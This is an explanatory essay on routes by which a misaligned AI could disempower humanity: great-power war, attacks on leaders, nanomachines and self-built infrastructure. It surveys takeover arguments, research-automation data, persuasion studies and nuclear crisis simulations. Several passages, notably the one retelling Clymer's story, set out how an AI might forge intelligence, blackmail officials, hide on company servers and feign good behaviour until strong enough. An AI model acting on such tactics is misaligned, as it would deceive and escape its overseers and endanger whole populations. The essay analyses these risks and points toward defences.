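# How a highly capable AI could disempower humanity without making a weapon: great-power war, attacks on leaders, nanomachines and self-built infrastructure

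## What does it mean for an AI to disempower humanity, and why do most accounts involve a weapon?

Some researchers fear that an artificial intelligence (AI) could one day disempower humanity. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people die. An AI capable enough to do this might have several ways of doing it, though public discussion mostly presents the outcome as human extinction and the means as a lethal engineered virus.

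### Power over people and power to act

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes two kinds of power that arguments about AI often conflate, power over someone and power to act. Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do things they would not otherwise do. It can be benign. A basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions has power over the team, but the players consent to it and gain from it. Bales calls this kind of power domination when it is illegitimate, for instance because its holder can ignore the interests of the people under it. Power to act is the capacity to do a broad range of things, above all to build a decent life with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. Bales calls the loss of that capacity incapacitation.

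Humanity as a whole can also lose influence. In Bales's terms, humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that human beings have no influence over the shape of civilisation, whether through voting, the whims of a human dictator or any other process in which people play a central part. Disempowerment as defined above is closest to this, but the loss must also last.

Disenfranchisement and extinction can each occur without the other. Bales imagines AI systems that run a civilisation across the Milky Way and leave people in charge of most of the Earth's resources. Nobody has died, and life on Earth may be good, but humanity has a say in almost nothing that happens from then on. Bales grants that some would refuse to call this disempowerment at all. Conversely, people could die out but leave a plan that AI systems carry out, so that in a sense humanity still directs events. In practice the two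 outcomes are linked. Extinction would almost always end human influence, and if systems with no concern for people ran the world, humanity would lose the protection it has today from having many important decisions made by people who want it to survive.

The AI in these accounts is usually misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Such a system need not hate anyone or want power for its own sake. Money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so a system that picks its actions by how well they serve its goal has a reason to acquire them. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. It has less force than it may seem to, because much depends on how large the goal is. A system that aims only to give sound advice on one stock trade within the next minute has little use for more resources, while a system that aims to make as much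 money as possible, with no limit of time or method, never has enough. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will come to have goals of the second sort.

Bales shows that AIs could gain a great deal of power without humans losing any. Domination does require a loser, because nobody can dominate without someone being dominated. But the instrumental convergence thesis is about power to act, which one party can gain without taking it from others. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and leaves everyone else better off too. Concluding that powerful AIs would leave humanity powerless therefore takes a further argument, and Bales offers two.

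In one account, the AI seeks power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. This is plausible only if the AI is strong enough to control people but still weak enough to benefit from their work or fear them. It is most plausible if the AI would gain more by force than by trade, which is far from certain. War damages even the winner, and people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

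In the other argument, the AI doesn't have to control anyone. If it gathers land, energy and factories without limit, it may leave people too little to live on or to shape a society with, even if they pose no threat to it and have nothing to offer it. This argument depends on the AI having very large, open-ended goals and the ability to act on them. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants such assumptions, but that the arguments for them are speculative and the matter is unsettled. In a footnote, Bales leans towards scepticism unless strong evidence emerges.

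### The weapons route

In the account most people have heard, an AI disempowers humanity with a weapon of mass destruction that it makes or has others make, usually an engineered pathogen. This is the weapons route. It doesn't include a nuclear war that an AI provoked between two states, because those states would be fighting with weapons they already own.

Pathogens are popular in these accounts partly because they make for a short story that is easy to follow. The economics writer Smith (2026), in *Here's how we're all going to die*, tells such a story in a few paragraphs about an angry teenager with an AI model. Readers also don't have to believe in a new kind of event, because plagues have killed large parts of populations and states have run biological weapons programmes. In 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning about extinction that named pandemics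 and nuclear war as the risks of comparable weight, as Veiga (2026) recalled in the Associated Press article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*.

Parts of the route can also be tested now. A developer can check whether its model helps with dangerous biological research, restrict that help, and report on the people who ask for it. According to Veiga, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and that its latest models had stronger safeguards. Incidents and safeguards like these can be reported, so this danger will get more coverage than one supported only by arguments.

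However, many of these accounts describe people misusing AI rather than a misaligned AI. In Smith's story, the teenager gives the order and the model obeys. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press survey published by ABC News, describes a biological attack scenario worked out by the research organisation RAND, in which people also oversee and carry out the attack. Misuse of this kind is a serious danger, but it leaves open whether an AI would ever take control for itself.

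### The debate of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that his case was narrower than the headlines suggested. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and he objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

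Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The estimate was widely repeated and sometimes misattributed. Veiga's report, for example, credits a 10% estimate to Coxon. Hubinger's figure is one well-placed person's judgement, and it concerns extinction, which is a narrower outcome than disempowerment. He did not describe in the post how AI would kill everyone.

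Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the pace of development. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Readers had some reason to take this seriously, because in July both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Veiga notes, however, that some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails. Taking over the internet would still not amount to controlling humanity, and readers wanted to know how one could lead to the other.

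Journalists who looked for those steps mostly found lists of possible routes. Veiga reported that experts had imagined routes ranging from weapons and pathogens to manipulating governments into conflict and disrupting food, energy and communications, but had no consensus on how likely any of them was. The ABC News survey covered nuclear war, biological weapons and misalignment. It also quoted Coxon's admission that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". A cybersecurity researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, quoted in the same survey, dismissed the arguments as "sci-fi" that helps the companies recruit. Franzen (2026) fears instead, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others.

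Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, put the complaint about vagueness most exactly. Risk analysts often write

R = H × E × V

where H is the hazard, E is the exposure (the value of what stands to be lost) and V is how vulnerable that thing is to the hazard. The exposure in this debate is enormous, at most every human life from some date onwards. But the hazard is just "AI", a word that covers too much to be useful in the formula. Benthall also asked what outcome could possibly be "similarly bad" to extinction, a phrase then in circulation among researchers. Lasting disempowerment is the natural candidate, though not every version of it is obviously terrible, and Bales deliberately leaves that question aside. On the hazard Benthall is right. Nobody can check a probability piece by piece when it comes without a mechanism.

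The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) focused on the same gap in his rebuttal, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He accepted that Coxon and Hubinger had described what people inside the companies believe, but denied that those people have special knowledge of how the world works outside their technical field. He allowed that superintelligence will presumably arrive at some point. But he argued that there is still a step between a superintelligence wanting to take over and every human being dying, and he had never seen anyone in that camp treat this step with sophistication. The best attempt he knew was Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he found its account of how AI would kill people weak and unconvincing. He added that such writers imagine a war between humans and machines while knowing nothing about how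 war works, and that a decade of their warnings had mainly brought the AI companies more money.

The remark about money concerns the effects of the warnings, not whether they are true. The demand for a mechanism is fair, and it is a strong objection to Hubinger's claim because killing everyone would be very hard. It is a weaker objection to the claim about disempowerment. An AI could take lasting control while billions of people lived on, so pointing to likely survivors does not answer that claim. The charge of ignorance about war matters more when an argument relies on wars between states.

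Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported in October that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and considers self-regulation by the companies insufficient. In a June 2023 interview, published as Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he described a scenario in which people use AI to cause mayhem in the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel escalates, perhaps to nuclear war. He doubted that this would end in extinction, but the scenario leads to catastrophe without any AI making a weapon.

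### The other routes

Four such paths recur in published arguments, mostly about an AI that could automate AI research by doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human help.

- **War between great powers.** An AI could deceive or manipulate states able to fight a major war against any other, today chiefly the United States and China, into a war that leaves them too weak to resist it.
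- **Attacks on leaders.** It could remove the people who would otherwise organise a response.
- **Nanomachines.** It could design machines built to molecular precision, too small to see, that move or assemble matter without human hands.
- **Self-built infrastructure.** It could expand a network of mines, power plants and factories run by machines until it no longer needed people for anything.

Great-power war and attacks on leaders would mainly weaken human resistance, while nanomachines and self-built infrastructure would mainly add to what the AI can do. These last two therefore resemble the scenario in which people lose out without anyone controlling them. The boundaries are loose, because nanomachines used against people would effectively be a weapon. The routes can also be combined with each other and with a pathogen. For example, a war might distract governments that would otherwise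 notice an AI's factories spreading.

If it is true that an AI "would not need" a weapon, even perfect safeguards on biological research would leave ways for an AI to take control. But an AI that could easily have a pathogen made might well use it, even if it didn't need to.

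## Why would an AI that can automate AI research have other routes?

Arguments that an AI would have several routes to disempowerment usually begin with its abilities and bring in the routes afterwards, as examples. Automated AI research matters to these arguments for two reasons. An AI that could do the work of AI researchers would probably be good at many other things, and it could also make its successors better. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

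1. AI research is hard, open-ended work.
2. A system that can do this work can run as a very large number of copies and can improve its successors.
3. The result will be strong at strategy, persuasion and engineering too.
4. Such a system can find plans that people have not thought of.
5. Blocking one route therefore does not make people safe.

The argument is about what a misaligned AI could do, not about its motives. An AI with exactly the goals its makers intended could have all the same abilities.

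### Karnofsky's version of 2022

Holden Karnofsky made a version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He asked readers to suppose that AI systems had, for whatever reason, begun to coordinate against humanity, and argued that they could win, in the literal sense that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

Earlier writers had mostly assumed that the AI would be superintelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, imagined one that could break into software across the world, manipulate people and plan better than any human. Karnofsky thought that even without such powers, AIs about as capable as people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

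His estimate of how many there might be starts from the fact that training an AI system (the long computation that produces it) takes far more computing power than running it. He assumed that the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train, and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. If its developer then spent the same amount of computing again on running copies, it would get

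10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

of work, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money, rent more computers with it, and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

Both inputs are guesses based on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. For the running cost, Karnofsky used a tenth of the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, the same sum gives about 30 million copies, which is still far more workers than any company has, so the conclusion holds even if the inputs are quite wrong. A bigger doubt is whether headcount is the right measure, because copies of one system are likely to share the same blind spots, and adding workers doesn't make a month-long experiment finish sooner.

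Karnofsky imagined this system arriving around 2036 and, for simplicity, assumed it would immediately be able to do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. But by late 2026, AI companies were already using AI for much of their own research, although it still failed at many of the tasks. So some of what Karnofsky had to assume can now be measured.

### How much AI research can AI do now?

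*Research acceleration*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, gives figures on how agents performed in the company's own research. Agents are AI systems that work through a task in many steps on their own. In October, they completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

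Complexity seems to help explain this gap, along with how easy success is to check. Ease of checking isn't enough to explain it, because engineers can also test whether serving code runs fast and correctly.

The 46% also covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably ones they thought an agent might manage. In September OpenAI had announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction. A figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday drew attention at the time. It measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, and people still decide what needs doing, as eWeek explained in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and that OpenAI's success charts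 left out uncertain outcomes.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In a project called CRUX, they tested whether agents could conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers. The three researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

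AI research includes hard, open-ended work, especially choosing which questions deserve months of effort and a large share of the computers, but most of what AI has taken over so far is other work. This is a problem for the argument, which treats AI research as a test of general ability. A company could automate most of its research by splitting it into small tasks with measurable results, and end up with very fast research but a system that still has poor judgement. An AI that also chose the questions well would be much better evidence of general ability, but no company has shown one yet.

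### Copies and successors

Copying is the least controversial part of the argument. A trained model is a set of files, so running another copy takes only more hardware. But running copies is not yet cheap. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's heaviest users ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Each bill presumably covers many agents, but bills this large suggest that a workforce of hundreds of millions is some way off. Use is still growing fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that the value of the coding-agent work OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. That figure measures spending rather than the quality of the resulting research.

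Whether AI is already improving its successors is harder to find out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the question at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

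METR made clear that the estimate is shaky. The acceleration could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from the published report. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' AI R&D abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

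The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took METR's estimate very seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down a great deal. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

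The forecasters reached the new date in several ways. Extending recent trends in straight lines or simple curves mostly gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. The group's own model, restricted to scenarios in which AI already speeds up progress 1.7 times, gave a middle estimate of February 2027. These results are not fully independent, because several depend on METR's estimate for one company. Another extends what staff report about their own productivity, which the forecasters concede may be too optimistic. The model had also just been badly wrong, since even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Because the model underestimated the speed-up, its error is a reason to take fast progress seriously, but it doesn't make the model's next date more reliable.

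Some people inside the companies are also uneasy. When OpenAI described in September how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

If automated AI research arrived in 2035 instead of 2027, people would have longer to prepare, but the AI would have the same routes to disempowering humanity.

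### Does research skill carry over to politics?

The weakest premise is that an AI good at research will also be good at strategy, persuasion and engineering. Anyone who starts from an AI that can automate AI research has to defend this premise, which Karnofsky didn't need to do because he assumed an AI that could do any remote worker's job.

General training may give an AI that can automate AI research the skills for other routes too, much as models that write code can also write speeches. Or, if the AI lacked a skill, it could build a successor that had it. This second argument is most convincing for skills that an AI can practice many times with quick feedback. An AI can attempt a programming problem a million times and see which attempts work, but nobody can run a thousand diplomatic crises to learn how to win one. Persuasion falls somewhere in between, since researchers can ask people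 afterwards whether they have changed their minds.

Two large experiments in 2026 did this. The first, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

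The researchers compared the AIs with strong human persuaders. They ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and recruited the best performers. They also recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The leading debaters, canvassers and tournament winners competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AIs were general-purpose models instructed to persuade by providing information.

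| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching barely helped the human debaters. Forty-three of them spent another eight hours with a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them, and they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that its advantage probably came from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, which was about 37, compared with 12 under those limits. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive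 as accurate ones.

The AI could also get people to act. In a final experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

The AI won by presenting more information, which doesn't look like political genius, and most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months later, its effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the humans' effect was no longer detectable. But even the slowed-down AI argued as well as coached debating champions, and it was built as a general assistant. This is some evidence that training for general ability also produces persuasive ability.

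The people in these experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't. They built a chatbot service, recruited registered voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

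The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. That is equivalent to a change of 1 percentage point versus 21 in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the uncertainty range for the 1-point change includes zero. The main difficulty was finding a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service for everyone, but by the end 40% of the covert group had still seen no mention of it. An earlier test on the same service showed that the persuasion itself could work. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favorably, and opinion shifted by 0.168 standard deviations.

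The result counts against a plan that depends on an AI quietly changing the minds of a whole population, but it is less reassuring about one that depends on swaying a few people. Basic income seldom comes up when someone is planning a trip, but an official using an AI to prepare for a crisis would be discussing that crisis with it all day. The persuasion also wouldn't have to last ten months if the decision was due within a week. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related worry, that a misaligned AI could sway the people responsible for auditing it.

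Officials, however, have colleagues, rivals and other sources of information, and they expect people to try to manipulate them. Neither experiment tested anyone in that position, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited. Political skill also involves building alliances and keeping people's trust for years, which a 14-minute chat doesn't measure. Persuasiveness does seem to come with general ability, but there is little evidence either way about other political skills.

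### Would people and organisations slow it down?

Kapoor and colleagues object more broadly that the pace of change depends more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on what AI can do. They accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same case earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species. Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example, because AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials that take years.

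If this is right, a system could excel at AI research for a long time without gaining much power in the outside world. And if AI stays weak at tasks where success is hard to verify, it will be weak at politics and war, where even historians disagree about which decisions worked.

People who expect fast progress can answer that AI research has few of these bottlenecks. It takes place inside companies that already own the computers and want the work to go faster, and it doesn't need patients, regulators or customers to change their habits. The superhuman researcher that Lifland and colleagues forecast would need to convince only its own employer. As for judgement, in their model AI already has "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to investigate. In the model's middle scenario, AI had matched a median human researcher by September 2026. But that figure comes from fitting a model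 to the speed of progress, and reviews by people who read what agents wrote are better evidence.

In his essay, Karnofsky instead expected people to remove most of the obstacles themselves, because putting AI in charge of companies, robots and even military equipment would be profitable. Meanwhile, the AIs could behave well for years, waiting until they were strong enough to act together.

The example of clinical trials also works less well for a hostile AI than for a helpful one. Trials take years partly because people insist on knowing that a drug is safe, and an AI that didn't care about patients could skip them. Laws and professional caution mostly slow down those who respect them. But anyone would still have to wait for concrete to set, deal with machines that break down, and find thousands of willing workers if the plan needed them. The objection is therefore stronger against plans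 that require a lot of construction or cooperation than against plans that require only a few people to make a terrible mistake.

### Unknown plans and shared steps

The claim that an AI could find plans nobody has thought of is difficult to test, and its defenders often compare it to chess, where a beginner can expect to lose to a master without foreseeing the moves. The strongest version, as in Bostrom's account, involves plans beyond human imagination, but the argument only needs a plan that the people in charge failed to prepare for. Human generals and thieves have made many such plans. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario do nothing very original. They earn money, win human allies and deceive the companies that run them, and they succeed through numbers and coordination.

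Even when an AI has many possible plans, closing one may achieve a lot if it shares steps with the others. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs are vulnerable early on because most of them run in a few large groups of servers, which people could shut down or attack if they realised what was happening. Before the AIs could build robots, take over computer systems or develop weapons, possibly biological ones, they would have to secure a site beyond human reach where they could run, perhaps on property bought by human allies, or hide their activity on the company's own machines.

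Nearly every route depends on a period like this, in which people either don't notice the AI's activity or can't stop it. Safeguards on biological research don't address this, and neither does a capability threshold (a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards) that covers only biology. Better computer security and closer monitoring of AI agents would make it harder for an AI to get through this period, whichever route it took next, including routes nobody has listed. Karnofsky warned against counting on any one method of stopping the AIs, such as shutting down servers. Kapoor and colleagues, who are much less worried about AI, also want several kinds of defence. They regard alignment as only one of these, and think the most neglected is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

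## Could an AI bring about a war between great powers, and would it gain from one?

An AI would not need to make any weapons to start a war between the United States and China, because both countries already have large arsenals. It would need both governments to decide to fight, but governments usually find a less destructive way to settle a dispute. Political scientists' standard explanation of why they sometimes fail to do so helps show what an AI would have to change.

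### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks what stops two sides from finding a deal that both prefer to war. War always causes losses, so whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on it in advance and not fight. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why they didn't reach such a deal, not just why a government thought fighting was worthwhile.

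In his model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory. The whole stake is worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the stake. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both sides prefer peace if A's share, x, satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

These settlements make up the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

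Suppose war would cause each side losses of 0.1 and both think A has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each, and any share for A from 0.4 to 0.6 is at least as good as war for both. Now suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.75, while B puts A's chance at 0.45. A wants at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, but B will give at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so no deal is acceptable to both. This happens whenever the gap between the two estimates (here 0.30) is larger than the combined losses (here 0.20).

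The model assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and that whatever is in dispute can be divided. Fearon thought both assumptions were usually reasonable, because few leaders have liked risk that much (he named Hitler as a possible exception) and states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another.

But two rational governments with the same facts would reach the same estimate. A disagreement must therefore come from facts that only one of them knows, and in principle they could resolve it by talking. Yet both have reasons to mislead, because a government that looks stronger or more determined than it is may get a better deal. Secrecy can have the same effect as lying. Many Russians had a very low opinion of Japan's forces before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and the historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, suggests that the Japanese army's policy of concealment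 may have been the cause.

In Fearon's other main explanation, a deal that both sides prefer to war exists, but one side can't trust the other to keep it. Suppose that A and B divide a stake worth 1 every year, and that A's chance of winning a war is about to fall permanently from 0.5 to 0.2. If A fights now, it can expect 0.4 a year, after subtracting 0.1 a year for the war's damage. If it waits, B will only have to offer 0.1 a year from next year on, because that is all a war would then be worth to A. Even if B hands over everything this year, A gets 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 over four years, compared with 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 from fighting. Both would do better with an even split every year than with war. B might sincerely promise one, but nothing would force B to keep the promise once it was stronger.

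An AI that wanted a war could therefore try to widen the gap between the two sides' estimates, or to destroy their trust in each other's promises. Based on the model, it would probably be hard to start a war between nuclear powers the first way. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so if the two sides' combined losses from a war would exceed the value of what they dispute, no disagreement about who would win can rule out a deal. The United States and China would lose far more in a nuclear war than almost anything they dispute is worth. So lies about military strength are more likely to start a war that leaders expect to stay small.

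A lie about intentions is more dangerous. If a government believes that its rival will attack regardless of any concessions, its only choice is between fighting now and fighting later on worse terms. The AI would still have to keep the government believing the lie while diplomats tried to correct it. The states' history of bluffing would help, because each government would expect the other to deny a plan to attack even if it were real.

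### The war in Clymer's story

The most detailed published story of an AI doing this is *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, by the AI safety researcher Clymer (2025). He considers the story disturbingly plausible, though he doesn't predict that it will happen. In it, an AI called U3 automates research at a fictional American company and secretly takes over the company's computers. U3 lets spies steal a copy of it, and within months it is also running in data centres in Israel, China and Russia.

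U3 plans to destroy society with engineered pathogens and then build its own industry faster than anyone else can recover. It expects to win, but surviving submarines and aircraft could still destroy its first factories. So it decides to have the great powers use up their weapons on each other first.

The scenario begins with planted documents and messages that, over several weeks, convince the CIA that China will invade Taiwan in three months. Meanwhile, China's leaders receive false reports that the United States is planning a strike on their AI supply chains. They believe the reports because the American military has been building up its forces in the Pacific and producing more munitions. Then an American warship near Taiwan receives a forged order that passes the usual checks, and it strikes a Chinese base. The president doesn't know how the strike happened, but decides that war was probably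 coming anyway and asks Congress to authorise it.

Within two weeks, both countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles, and their navies and airbases are badly worn down. U3 was aiming for a full nuclear war, but officials become suspicious about how the fighting started, which prevents one. U3 releases the pathogens anyway, and the United States and China quickly sign an emergency treaty against their common enemy.

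In Fearon's terms, U3 undermines the two sides' trust in each other and hardly changes their views of who would win. Each government comes to believe that the other has already decided to fight, so it prepares for war, and the other takes those preparations as proof. This is the most convincing part of the story, because the evidence that alarms each government is partly real, and after a while the AI has to forge very little.

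The story is less convincing about what the two governments would do during those weeks. They would presumably talk to each other, and their intelligence agencies would look for confirmation from sources that U3 didn't control. Clymer deals with this by letting U3 blackmail officials and giving it access to almost everything, from government messaging apps to military communications, though a real AI might have much less access.

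Fearon returned to the subject in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, though Fearon uses the term for everything from today's systems to superintelligence. If an AI could break into nuclear command systems, he proposes isolating those systems much more strictly from outside networks. But he says he isn't sure what anyone could do about an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, and that nuclear weapons might not be among the top five problems in such a world.

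In Clymer's story, the war is also only preparation. The pathogens cause nearly all the deaths, so the story is a version of the weapons route with a war added to improve the odds. For a war to replace the weapon, it would have to do much more damage than this one, or the AI would need another way to take control afterwards.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

Nobody has caught an AI trying to start a war, but an AI's mistake has already caused a dangerous moment between the American military and China. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on unnamed sources. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made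 plans to board the ship, but people discovered in time that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

The chatbot wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but its false claim got through an intelligence system and nearly led armed forces to act against another great power. Officials acting on false information from an AI is one of the less plausible-looking steps in Clymer's story, and it has nearly happened by accident.

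On the other hand, the checks worked, and even a boarding would have been a long way from a war, because governments have many chances to calm things down after an incident at sea. A deliberate forgery might be harder to catch than an error, since a forger can plant supporting evidence elsewhere. But every such mistake gives militaries a reason to check AI-written reports more carefully, which would make a later forgery less likely to succeed.

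### How language models behave in simulated crises

An AI might not have to forge anything if leaders asked it for advice. Several researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, act when playing national leaders in a crisis.

The most detailed of these studies is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, who works at King's College London, had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed superpowers. One state had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

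On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked the actions on a scale that went up to 1,000, but the models received only descriptions without the numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and it disclosed the accident only to that model.

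In all but one of the games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning a large attack on the other country itself. None of the models ever chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even when they were losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

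| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. In games with no fixed end, it was so restrained that the other models took advantage of it and beat it every time. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem very cautious.

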